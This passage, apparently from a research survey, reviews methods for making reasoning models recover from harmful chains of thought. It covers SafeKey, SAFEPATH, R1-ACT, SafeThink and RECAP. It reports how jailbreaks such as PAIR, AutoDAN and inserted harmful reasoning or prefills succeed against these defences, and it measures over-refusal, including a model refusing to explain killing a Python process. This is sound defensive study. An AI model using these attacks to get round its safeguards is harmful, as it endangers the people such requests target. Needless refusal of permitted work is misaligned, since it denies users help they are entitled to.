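The probe's training data may have inflated the results for long prefills. All of its harmful examples came from a jailbroken GPT model, while the harmless ones came from other sources. The harmful prefills in the tests also came from a jailbroken GPT model, so the probe could have learned to recognise that model's style.

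Style is unlikely to explain everything, because the probe also caught harmful answers that the attacked models wrote themselves. The probe was also selective, flagging 0.4% of Gemma's answers on XSTest, compared with 6.2% for rethinking and 20.6% for the direct question. These figures exclude Gemma's own refusals, which were 14.0%. In one harmful example, features inside Gemma that are linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became active at the inserted marker.

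Further training can weaken the signal. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary, harmless instructions, the probe still caught more than 99% of 100-token prefills on Gemma. But AutoDAN's success rate against the probe rose from 2% before fine-tuning to 50% after 500 steps.

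## Safety reflection inside long chains of thought

R2D gives a model special tokens for judging its steps, but reasoning models already reconsider their steps in ordinary words. While solving a mathematics problem, they write "wait" or "alternatively", recheck a step and sometimes abandon it. In the same way, a model that begins reasoning toward a harmful answer can notice the harm in its chain of thought and change course before it starts the answer. A passage in which it assesses whether continuing would be harmful is called safety reflection.

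### Does the habit carry over from mathematics?

Without further training, models mostly do not notice and reverse harmful output during a long chain of thought. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without reasoning first. On the deception questions in AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, its safety score was 0.90 without reasoning and 0.71 with it, where 1 is safest. The weights were the same, so reasoning must account for the drop, although part of the drop may come from harmful text in the reasoning that never reached the answer.

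Most other evidence comes from small models that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, called R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B here after their size. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models lack the knowledge to refuse by showing them 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests and asking which were which. R1-7B and R1-8B did about as well as ordinary chat models of similar size. Yet R1-7B complied with 80.2% of harmful requests in two other test sets, and telling it to decide first whether the request was harmful lowered this only to 54.6%.

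Reflection can also lead a model toward harmful output. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained R1-7B on 1,000 responses to jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless examples. DeepSeek-R1 had written the jailbreak responses, and a classifier had judged them safe. After training, PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request, still succeeded 54% of the time, down from 66%.

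They blame a pattern they call weak vacillation, in which the reasoning rejects the core request, such as how to make a bomb, but then wavers over whether to play the character in the jailbreak prompt. Because this text is not harmful, the classifier did not remove it, and its share of the data rose from 33% to 66% after filtering. Removing every other risky pattern did not make the trained model safer, but removing weak vacillation as well cut attack success from 45% to 21%. Rechecking a step tends to expose mistakes in mathematics, but here it led the model to reconsider a refusal it had already reached.

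Longer reflection was no better either. The next table averages results over four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Attack success is measured on plain harmful requests, persuasive rewrites and PAIR attacks, and over-refusal is measured on XSTest.

| Reasoning in the safety examples | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning | 40.8% | 1.9% |
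| Long reasoning, prompted to refuse without wavering | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| Short reasoning by GPT-4o | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| A checklist of eight kinds of harm | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| None, only a refusal | 31.5% | 4.8% |

A brief check worked about as well as a long one. Training on bare refusals was unreliable, with attack success ranging from 1.3% on one model to 63.3% on another.

### The key sentence

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SafeKey*, looked for the point in a chain of thought that settles whether the response will be safe. They read 60 responses to harmful requests, 30 from R1-8B and 30 from a version with safety training. Every response began by restating the request. The next sentence, which they call the key sentence, indicated whether the response would be safe in 26 of the R1-8B responses and all 30 from the safety-trained version.

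Given the request for a text message that tricks a neighbour out of her PIN, the model might begin, "The user wants a message that looks like it comes from the neighbour's bank." It will probably refuse if the key sentence is "Hmm, this is concerning", and will probably help if it is "First, I need to think about how banks word their messages". This is a correlation in a small hand-labelled sample, and R1-8B sometimes raised a safety concern early but answered anyway.

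The researchers then tested whether the restatement contains enough information to trigger a concerned key sentence. They collected 148 restatements from cases where a jailbreak had succeeded against the safety-trained model, and gave them back to the same model without the original prompt. It judged 80.4% of the requests unsafe, compared with 59.9% for GPT-4o. The model could apparently recognise many of these requests once the attacker's wording was removed. But all 148 were harmful, so a model that labels everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The test needs harmless restatements for comparison.

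### Two additional training objectives

SafeKey trains the model to use its restatement better. It starts with ordinary SFT on STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 harmful requests with safety reasoning and 915 harmless ones. GPT-4o marked where the restatement ends in each example, and the researchers checked the harder cases by hand.

The first new objective attaches two small classifiers to the model during training. Write x for the request, U for the restatement and K for the key sentence. One classifier reads the model's final-layer hidden states averaged over x and U, and the other reads the average over U alone:

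$$S_1 = \sigma(w_1 \cdot \bar h_{x,U} + b_1) \qquad S_2 = \sigma(w_2 \cdot \bar h_{U} + b_2)$$

Each predicts whether the request is safe. With y as the correct label, 0 or 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\big[y\log S_i + (1-y)\log(1-S_i)\big]$$

Unlike the probe training in Any-Depth Alignment, this loss also updates the model, so its hidden states separate safe from unsafe requests more clearly. The researchers discard the classifiers after training.

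The second objective hides the request and trains the model to write the key sentence from the restatement alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(K_t \mid U, K_{<t})$$

The probability is not conditioned on the prompt x, so the model cannot rely on the attacker's wording and has to use its own summary. Both terms have a weight of 0.2 in the total loss and enter it only after 60% of training, because adding them earlier disrupted ordinary learning.

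### SafeKey's results

The table gives the percentage of responses, including both reasoning and answer, that GPT-4o rated 5 out of 5 for harm. WildJailbreak is a collection of jailbreak prompts, and the multi-turn attacks build up to the harmful request over a conversation. The average covers six tests. The last column instead gives the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model did not refuse.

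| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | Multi-turn | 20-token prefill | Average | XSTest not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | None | 70.0% | 42.0% | 66.1% | 51.9% | 94.4% |
| R1-7B | SFT | 42.0% | 44.8% | 29.8% | 25.6% | 77.2% |
| R1-7B | SafeKey | 22.4% | 37.8% | 16.5% | 17.8% | 70.4% |
| R1-8B | None | 72.8% | 42.7% | 70.2% | 49.5% | 96.8% |
| R1-8B | SFT | 27.6% | 48.3% | 24.0% | 23.2% | 82.6% |
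| R1-8B | SafeKey | 18.0% | 39.9% | 12.4% | 16.3% | 78.2% |
| R1-14B | None | 56.4% | 37.1% | 48.8% | 36.9% | 97.4% |
| R1-14B | SFT | 20.8% | 37.1% | 18.2% | 17.6% | 87.4% |
| R1-14B | SafeKey | 10.8% | 30.8% | 7.4% | 11.1% | 83.2% |

SafeKey beats SFT at every model size, by about seven points on average. The abstract's figure of 9.6 covers only the four tests least like the training data. Neither kind of training does much against multi-turn attacks, and SafeKey's refusal rate on harmless prompts is four to seven points higher than SFT's.

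The prefilling result may be weak evidence of recovery. The prefills are the first 20 tokens of R1-8B's own harmful responses, which normally begin with a restatement, so they probably end before the key sentence and leave the model to write it. A prefill that included a harmful key sentence would test whether the model can recover after the point that usually determines whether its response is safe.

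Nearly all of SafeKey's gain comes from the classifiers. Used alone, they lower the average harm rate by 6.5 points across the three models, compared with 1.7 for hiding the request and 7.1 for both. So the idea that the model should rely on its own restatement of the request has less support than the overall results suggest, although one of the two classifiers reads the restatement separately. The researchers also found that SafeKey's key sentences put more attention weight on the restatement than SFT's do, but this does not show that the restatement changed the decision.

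Zhou and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against human ratings of 100 responses and found 92% agreement. The judge and the human raters disagreed most often when the reasoning gave away harmful information and the response added a disclaimer. GPT-4o scored these cases as a 4, so the harm rates miss some leaks. In the WildJailbreak half of the sample, GPT-4o found 17 of the 19 harmful responses, while Llama Guard 3, which many other researchers use, found 13.

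### A fixed sentence at the start

*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses far less training. It teaches the model to open its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" when a request is harmful. The loss covers only the eight tokens of this primer, and the model reasons freely after it. Training R1-8B took 1.5 minutes.

Harmful responses to StrongREJECT requests fell from 37.3% to zero on that model, and PAIR's success rate fell from 95.0% to 26.3%. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, also fell, from 90.4% to 84.0%, although the paper describes reasoning ability as intact.

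In the prefilling test, the attacker starts the reasoning with "Okay, let's provide clear instructions to assist the user", which occupies the position where the model learned to put the primer. The attack's success rate fell from 18.1% to 8.6% on R1-8B and from 26.2% to 18.6% on R1-7B. On both models, this was the smallest proportional reduction among five attacks.

The trained model also repeats the primer later in its reasoning, although nobody trained it to. R1-8B wrote it 0.22 times per problem on MATH-500, 1.71 times per StrongREJECT request and more than eight times per PAIR attack. Jeung and colleagues see this as the model renewing its caution whenever the reasoning drifts toward harm. That may be right, but the counts do not show whether the later primers changed anything. The model could also be repeating the primer because the earlier ones had little effect.

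The primer also works without training if the software inserts it at run time. This cut harmful StrongREJECT responses from 37.3% to 9.8% on R1-8B and from 49.2% to 14.8% on R1-7B. Putting "Wait, lastly we need to think about safety" at the end of the reasoning instead left the rates 18.1 and 30.4 points higher, at roughly 28% and 45%. The late reminder helped little, at least on R1-7B. The wording also differed, so position may not be the only cause, but the result is discouraging for efforts to make a model turn back after it has planned a whole harmful answer.

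### An explicit verdict

R1-ACT trains a model to add one step to its usual reasoning pattern. After restating the request, the model judges it harmful or harmless in a sentence beginning "I think this instruction is", before working on a solution. In the training examples for harmful requests, the reasoning ends right after this judgment. The training set has 900 harmful examples and 100 harmless ones.

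On R1-8B, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 79.4% to 9.8%, compared with 17.5% after training on STAR-1. In an ablation on R1-7B, training on bare refusals cut compliance from 79.1% to 3.3% but lowered the average score on mathematics and coding from 72.6 to 55.8. Adding the verdict step raised the score to 69.8, with compliance at 4.1%, so the step mainly preserved ability. But the model then answered only 22.4% of harmless XSTest prompts. Adding the 100 harmless examples raised this to 69.6% but also raised compliance with harmful requests to 17.1%.

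A verdict on the request worked less well for Jeung and colleagues. When they replaced their primer with "I think it's a harmful request", R1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 dropped to 47.6% because the model called harmless problems harmful and stopped. The verdict's position may explain the difference, since R1-ACT's verdict comes after a restatement of the request, while theirs came at the start of the reasoning.

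R1-ACT doesn't train the model to revisit its judgment of whether a request is harmful, so a wrong judgment is hard to correct. When asked how to make chlorine gas at home "purely for educational purposes", the trained R1-7B wrote that the request was not harmful and went on to answer it. It also wrongly refused to explain how to kill a Python process.

### Inserting a phrase when a monitor objects

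*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeThink, a method that leaves the model itself unchanged. Llama Guard 3 scores the reasoning after each step. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model continue from there.

The researchers chose the phrase from GPT-4's suggestions, looking for one that made the next step safer while changing the model's predictions as little as possible. Phrases containing "safely" raised the reasoning above the threshold, while phrases that didn't mention safety, such as "Wait, think again", left it below. With the chosen phrase, sampling two alternative next steps was enough to get above the threshold, but without it even the best of 20 stayed below.

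This is the most direct evidence that the mathematical habit of reconsidering does not transfer to safety by itself. A bare "wait" prompts the model to reconsider, but under a jailbreak the model seems to reconsider how to do the task rather than whether to do it. However, a classifier scored the steps, and it may rate a step as safer just because the step mentions safety.

The tests used six models that reason about images as well as text. In a comparison of run-time defences, the average attack success rate was 44.0% with no defence, 31.8% with SAFEPATH's inserted primer and 5.3% with SafeThink. Accuracy on visual mathematics problems barely changed. However, only SafeThink had a classifier checking every step. A fairer baseline would use the same classifier to stop the response, which would show how much SafeThink's inserted phrase adds.

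Allowing the phrase only in the first three steps was enough to sharply reduce attack success on the three models tested this way. The result provides little evidence about whether intervening later would also work.

Zheng and colleagues' *Self-Guard* also intervenes at run time, but it applies its reminders and hidden-state shift to every request. On Qwen3-4B, PAIR attacks succeeded 3% of the time against Self-Guard, compared with 17% against SafeKey and 11% against plain training on STAR-1, though SafeKey did better on the undisguised requests in HarmBench.

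### Uncertainty at the word "wait"

Jia and colleagues tried to measure how training affects reflection. They trained R1-7B with reinforcement learning on STAR-1's requests and compared it with SFT on the same dataset. The model trained with reinforcement learning was slightly safer on AttaQ (0.78 against 0.76) and safer by a wider margin on AIR-Bench (0.66 against 0.59). They did not test targeted attacks.

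They then took reasoning that the original model had written, fed the same text to all three versions, and looked at four reflection words: "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively". At each one they computed the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty in bits:

$$H_t = -\sum_v P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log_2 P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more options.

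| Model | Harmful requests (AttaQ) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| SFT | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 3.00 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning suppresses unsafe exploration on harmful requests while preserving exploration in mathematics. The results are consistent with this but are only indirect evidence of better reflection.

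Entropy measures how sure a model is of its next token, so the value is the same whether that token leads to a refusal or to the next line of a recipe. If only two tokens were possible, 0.24 bits would mean probabilities of about 96% and 4%, and 0.09 bits about 99% and 1%. The trained models were also reading text that the original model had written. Writing on their own, they might never have reached those sentences, or might not have written "wait" there.

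Jia and colleagues link SFT's lower entropy to weaker reasoning, but their SFT model scored slightly higher than the original on the AIME 2024 mathematics test (46.9% against 46.3%). A more direct test of safety reflection would let each model write its own reasoning and count how often it refuses after starting to plan something harmful and then writing "wait".

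## RECAP: training reasoning models to override harmful reasoning

SafeKey and SAFEPATH improve how a model starts to reason about a harmful request, but their tests provide much less evidence about what happens after several paragraphs of reasoning have gone wrong. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Smith and colleagues (2026) trained models to recover from such reasoning. Their method, RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling), inserts flawed reasoning into the model's chain of thought and rewards the model based on the final answer it reaches from there.

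### Two hundred words from another model

Before training, the researchers measured how closely models follow reasoning they did not write. They gave the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT to five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The safety score is the percentage of final answers that GPT-4o judged safe, so higher is better, unlike with attack success rates.

R1-1.5B was the least safe of the five and R1-32B the safest. The researchers took the first 200 words of each one's reasoning, inserted them into the other models' chains of thought and let those models continue. They also tested Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with different training.

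| Model | Nothing inserted | R1-1.5B's reasoning inserted | R1-32B's reasoning inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 14.01 | – | 51.12 |
| R1-7B | 35.94 | 20.77 | 63.58 |
| R1-8B | 57.83 | 45.05 | 71.24 |
| R1-14B | 67.75 | 47.59 | 69.33 |
| R1-32B | 72.20 | 35.14 | 74.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.21 | 76.68 | 84.35 |

Inserting reasoning from R1-1.5B cut the safety scores of the other four distilled models by an average of 36.4%, while inserting reasoning from R1-32B raised the scores of the four smaller models by an average of 91.7%. Both figures average each model's relative change, which exaggerates the rise because R1-1.5B's score more than tripled from a very low start. In percentage points, scores fell by an average of 21 and rose by an average of 20. As a control, R1-32B also continued from its own first 200 words. Its score hardly moved, so the content of the inserted text matters more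 than the act of inserting it.

Qwen3-4B lost safety under both treatments, which fits the pattern because both pieces of reasoning came from models less safe than itself. The safer of the two, R1-32B, was the safest distilled model, but on its own it scored 23 points below Qwen3-4B.

This is a harder test than SafeKey's 20-token prefill, because 200 words of reasoning probably include the key sentence.

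The same thing happens with needless refusals. Qwen3-4B was helpful on 84.0% of harmless XSTest prompts by itself and on 93.2% when it started from R1-32B's reasoning. R1-32B dropped from 97.2% to 88.0% when it started from Qwen3-4B's reasoning. Peng and colleagues consider this a general weakness and, like Qi and colleagues, attribute it to a lack of training in recovering from a bad start.

### Building the flawed reasoning

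RECAP provides that practice by pairing harmful requests with reasoning that leans toward helping, and harmless requests with reasoning that leans toward refusing. For the text message that tricks a neighbour out of her PIN, the reasoning might be, "Banks usually open with a security warning, so the message should mention a locked account." For the question about which household cleaners to store apart, it might be, "This could help someone make a toxic gas, so I should decline."

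The researchers used R1-7B to generate the permissive reasoning, since it already complies with many harmful requests. To generate the refusing reasoning, they fine-tuned R1-7B on the harmful requests in STAR-1, which made it refuse too often, and collected its reasoning on harmless prompts.

During training, the model continues from the inserted text 16 times for each prompt, each time finishing its reasoning and writing an answer. IBM's safety classifier, Granite Guardian, scores the answers to harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B scores the answers to harmless ones, giving 1 for helping, 0 for refusing and 0.5 for unclear cases. Neither scores the reasoning. The model therefore gets a higher reward for reaching a good answer than for following the inserted text to its conclusion.

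### The objective

The training algorithm is DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the algorithm behind RLBF. In simplified form, it maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \sum_{t=t_0}^{|o_i|} \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t})}\right], \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here oᵢ is the i-th output, including its reasoning, and Rᵢ is its reward. The fraction compares each token's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the model that generated the outputs. As in GRPO, Aᵢ is positive for outputs with rewards above the group's average and negative for those below it. N is the number of tokens in the sum. The full version of the formula also limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability.

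The detail specific to RECAP is the starting point t₀. It is 1 for an ordinary prompt and k + 1 for a prompt with k tokens of inserted reasoning, so the update skips the inserted tokens.

The model did not write the inserted tokens, so it should get neither credit nor blame for them. If the sum included them, a safe answer would also earn credit for the harmful reasoning before it. Most of that credit would cancel out, because the 16 outputs share the same inserted text and their values of Aᵢ add up to zero. But the inserted tokens would still count toward N, and several hundred of them would dilute what the model learns from the tokens it wrote.

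Training on recovery examples also leaves harmful text out of the loss, but it gives the model a refusal to imitate, while RECAP leaves the model to find its own way back to safe reasoning. Two related methods give the model more guidance. *AdvChain* uses "Temptation-Correction" examples to teach recovery from harmful drift and "Hesitation-Correction" examples to teach recovery from needless caution. *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention* removes steps in which the model complies with a harmful request, substitutes text that triggers safer reasoning, and builds preference pairs from the results.

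Inserting harmful reasoning may also keep blunt requests useful for reinforcement learning. DAPO discards a prompt if all 16 outputs score zero or all score above a set threshold, because comparing them would not be useful. A blunt request therefore stops contributing to training once the model reliably refuses it. Harmful reasoning should make some of the 16 attempts fail again, so the model can learn from the difference between failed and successful attempts.

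### Results with and without inserted reasoning

The researchers trained R1-8B (built on Llama) and R1-14B (built on Qwen) on 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the safety prompts and none of the mathematics problems came with 500 words of flawed reasoning. The DAPO baseline used the same prompts without the inserted reasoning, so it is a fair test of what the insertion adds.

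The next table shows averages over three runs. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of safe answers, and the last two give the percentage of helpful answers to harmless prompts. FORTRESS is a set of 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, with a matching harmless set.

| Model | Training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, reasoning inserted | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS | XSTest | FORTRESS, harmless |
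|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | None | 57.83 | 45.05 | 24.40 | 60.83 | 90.40 | 90.00 |
| R1-8B | SFT on STAR-1 | 77.00 | 59.42 | 75.50 | 78.49 | 78.40 | 86.00 |
| R1-8B | DAPO | 96.81 | 79.23 | 72.90 | 68.86 | 78.00 | 82.80 |
| R1-8B | RECAP | 99.68 | 98.70 | 88.75 | 86.84 | 91.87 | 91.80 |
| R1-14B | None | 68.69 | 49.20 | 34.40 | 57.91 | 96.00 | 95.00 |
| R1-14B | SFT on STAR-1 | 82.74 | 59.11 | 74.50 | 79.05 | 86.40 | 93.20 |
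| R1-14B | DAPO | 99.04 | 80.51 | 77.60 | 67.85 | 96.80 | 95.00 |
| R1-14B | RECAP | 99.04 | 98.08 | 91.65 | 80.17 | 96.80 | 97.60 |

On plain harmful requests, DAPO leaves almost no room for improvement. When harmful reasoning is inserted, RECAP is much safer. R1-8B scored 79.23 for safety under DAPO and 98.70 under RECAP, which is roughly 65 harmful answers compared with four. The inserted text came from R1-1.5B in this test and from R1-7B in training, so the models were not just recognising one model's style, although both R1-1.5B and R1-7B learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

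DAPO also did a lot for recovery without ever training on inserted reasoning, raising R1-8B's score in this test from 45.05 to 79.23. That is awkward for a proof that appears in a version of the paper. The proof splits a model's expected reward according to β, the share of cases that begin from flawed reasoning:

$$J_{\text{eval}} = (1-\beta)\,J_{\text{clean}} + \beta\,J_{\text{pre}}$$

The proof then assumes that RECAP does about as well as DAPO on clean starts, and that DAPO makes almost no progress on flawed ones. RECAP's advantage follows almost directly from these assumptions, but the second is wrong by 34 points for R1-8B and 31 for R1-14B. The experiments are much better evidence for RECAP than the proof.

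The jailbreak results may be the most important, because the model writes all of its own reasoning in those tests. RECAP beat DAPO by 14 to 16 points on WildJailbreak and by 12 to 18 on FORTRESS. Peng and colleagues argue that jailbreaks push a model into unsafe reasoning, which RECAP has trained it to reverse. But DAPO was a weak baseline on FORTRESS, where simple fine-tuning on STAR-1 beat it and came within about a point of RECAP on R1-14B. That fine-tuning also made both models refuse harmless prompts more often.

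Granite Guardian supplied the safety reward, and GPT-4o or the FORTRESS rubrics scored the tests, so RECAP avoids the circularity of the reset experiments, where one classifier did both jobs. But the tests cover only final answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues also scored SafeKey's reasoning. A response whose chain of thought works out a dangerous procedure therefore counts as safe if it ends in a refusal.

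### Over-refusal

RECAP reports reduced over-refusal in its abstract, and the reduction is clear compared with DAPO on R1-8B. DAPO lowered that model's XSTest score from 90.40 to 78.00, while RECAP raised it to 91.87. On R1-14B, DAPO did not lower the XSTest score, and RECAP's score was identical to DAPO's. RECAP gained only 0.8 to 2.6 points over the untrained models across the two tests, so it mostly avoids the over-refusal that the usual training can add.

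The size of that drawback is uncertain. When the researchers left the mathematics problems out of training, the DAPO version of R1-8B scored 90.40 on XSTest. When they kept the problems but replaced the graded safety reward with a yes-or-no one, it scored 89.20, against 95.20 for RECAP. Much of RECAP's 14-point advantage in the main comparison seems to come from an unusually poor DAPO run or setting.

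It is also unclear whether the refusing reasoning is responsible for full RECAP's XSTest score. In the experiments without mathematics, the researchers inserted reasoning only into harmful prompts. When they did this for half of those prompts, the model still scored 92.00 on XSTest, about the same as full RECAP.

### Share, length and source

Those smaller experiments, all on R1-8B, vary one feature of the inserted reasoning at a time. The first table shows results for different shares of harmful prompts that come with inserted reasoning.

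| Share with inserted reasoning | StrongREJECT, reasoning inserted | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.54 | 69.15 | 71.32 | 90.40 |
| 25% | 95.21 | 67.15 | 71.92 | 96.00 |
| 50% | 96.46 | 79.25 | 80.40 | 92.00 |
| 75% | 96.81 | 85.79 | 85.18 | 91.16 |
| 100% | 97.44 | 80.40 | 82.66 | 89.80 |

A share of 25% produced most of the improvement against inserted reasoning, but resistance to jailbreaks showed no real gain until the share was higher. So a model can learn to reject inserted text without becoming more resistant to jailbreaks.

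At 100%, jailbreak resistance fell back. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model that always receives an opening never learns to begin safe reasoning by itself. This can explain only part of the drop, because the model still answered 98.72% of plain StrongREJECT requests safely, so any trouble starting was confined to disguised requests. The researchers chose 50% as the best compromise between safety and helpfulness, although 75% was safer against both sets of jailbreaks.

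Longer insertions helped up to a point. Going from 100 words to 500 raised the WildJailbreak score from 73.85 to 83.71. At 700 words, it fell to 80.55 and the XSTest score fell from 91.20 to 86.80, although FORTRESS safety continued to rise. The researchers think the model starts to rely too much on the inserted text at that length.

Changing the source of the inserted reasoning had the largest effect. The researchers used harmful requests from STAR-1 and inserted either unsafe reasoning from R1-1.5B or the safe reasoning included in the dataset.

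| Inserted reasoning | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, reasoning inserted | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 98.05 | 96.81 | 89.50 | 91.55 |
| None | 97.44 | 82.42 | 63.40 | 92.00 |
| Safe | 71.88 | 57.83 | 33.85 | 96.60 |

Inserting good reasoning did more harm than inserting none because it leaves the model very little to do. The model continues from a decision to refuse, writes a refusal and receives the reward without having to recognise the danger for itself. If all 16 attempts succeed, DAPO discards the prompt. The update skips inserted tokens, so the model does not learn to write the safe reasoning either.

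The results of fine-tuning on STAR-1 support this explanation. The loss in that training included the safe reasoning, so the model learned to produce it, and R1-8B scored 75.50 on WildJailbreak. With safe reasoning supplied as context, it scored 33.85, not far above the untrained model's 24.40.

### Does more self-reflection explain the gain?

Peng and colleagues attribute RECAP's robustness to a change in how the models reason. Their main example is a request for instructions on building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Starting from the same permissive opening, the DAPO model continues listing steps, while the RECAP model writes, "But wait, why would someone want to do this?" and then refuses.

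To measure this more widely, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each of R1-14B's chains of thought contained self-reflection. This included revising an earlier claim or explicitly recognising an unsafe statement.

| Test | Training | Chains with self-reflection | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, reasoning inserted | DAPO | 59.7% | 80.51% |
| StrongREJECT, reasoning inserted | RECAP | 83.4% | 98.08% |
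| WildJailbreak | DAPO | 43.9% | 77.60% |
| WildJailbreak | RECAP | 74.2% | 91.65% |

Reflection and safety rise together, but a model can be safe without reflecting. On WildJailbreak, 77.60% of the DAPO model's answers were safe but only 43.9% of its chains contained reflection, so at least a third of its answers were safe without reflection. For RECAP, the minimum is about 17%. RECAP's reflection rate was 30 points higher than DAPO's and its safety rate was 14 points higher, so much of the additional reflection may have made no difference to the answer.

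The definition may overstate the link between reflection and refusal. When a chain begins with several hundred words of harmful reasoning, almost any explanation for refusing will involve recognising something unsafe. GPT-4o would then count that explanation as reflection, whether or not it led to the refusal.

In another of the paper's examples, a model recovers without any obvious reversal. The prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and the inserted reasoning labels the question unsafe and rules out giving instructions. The RECAP model never withdraws the claim that the question is unsafe. It offers "alternative solutions", which are the requested instructions for stopping the process with a task manager or the command line.

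That behaviour is consistent with the reward, which depends only on the answer. A model can get the reward by correcting the flawed reasoning or by learning to rely less on its reasoning when it writes the answer. The RECAP models probably do some of the latter, since their answers stay safe even when an attacker replaces the entire chain of thought and gives them no chance to reflect. To show that reflection itself produces the safe answers, researchers would have to remove or alter the reflective passages, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answers change.

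## An independent test: does safety reflection change the decision?

Most of the evidence that reflection makes models safer comes from researchers testing their own methods. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), all at Princeton, tested nine methods built by others. They asked whether reasoning models use their chain of thought to decide between refusing and complying, and whether safety methods make them do so more. They conclude that current models do little of this and that the methods don't help, though both conclusions need some qualification.

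### Four models and four judges

The models were Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning (14 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-20B. The 2,500 harmful prompts consisted of 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and the 500 adversarial prompts in FORTRESS. The 2,885 harmless prompts came from OR-Bench-Hard, FalseReject and CoCoNot, three collections that test for needless refusals.

The researchers chose hard prompts because the four models complied with only 3% to 12% of AdvBench's blunt requests, which leaves little room to measure an improvement. On FORTRESS, the models complied with 45% to 91%.

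Four safety classifiers each labeled every final answer as a refusal or not. Where the analysis needed a yes or no, an answer counted as a refusal if at least three classifiers labeled it one, and as compliance otherwise. A systematic error in one classifier therefore matters less here than in the reset experiments, which used only one. Because the labels measure refusal rather than harm, a model that replies to a jailbreak with harmless generalities probably counts as complying, so these rates are not directly comparable with the harm scores for SafeKey or RECAP.

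### Predicting the outcome from the first token

In the first experiment, each model answered every prompt once, including 3,865 additional harmless prompts. The researchers trained a linear probe on the final-layer hidden state at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the model would refuse in its final answer. They tested the probe only on prompts that were not in its training data.

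The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the models. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliance, so guessing would give 0.5. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, ranged from 76% to 88%. A second probe that saw only the model's first word did little better than guessing, so the information is in the hidden state rather than in an opening word such as "Okay".

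The researchers also measured how far apart the two groups of hidden states are at each position t in the reasoning. Write μ_R and μ_C for the average hidden states of refusals and compliances, and Σ_W for the variation within the two groups. The separation is

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr} \Sigma_W(t)}$$

The signal was high at the first token, fell through the body of the reasoning and rose again at the end. Five more models showed the same pattern, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Within the prompt, the signal stayed weak for most of the user's request and rose sharply just before the reasoning began.

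### Resampling after part of the reasoning

The second experiment tested how settled the outcome is partway through. The researchers sampled eight chains of thought per prompt and cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each of these prefixes they sampled eight final answers. If q is the share of the eight that refuse, the continuation variance is the average over prefixes of

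$$4q(1-q)$$

If half of the answers are refusals, q is 0.5 and the prefix scores 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum. If 95% are refusals, it scores 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19. With only eight answers, a prefix with a 50% chance of refusal has an expected score of 0.875, because the answers often split unevenly.

After 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 for every model, and it fell further as the prefixes grew. An average just under 0.2 could mean that nearly every prefix leads to one decision about 94% of the time, or that slightly more than three-quarters of the prefixes always lead to one decision and the rest are equally likely to lead to either. In the second case, further reasoning could still change the decision for a sizeable minority of prompts.

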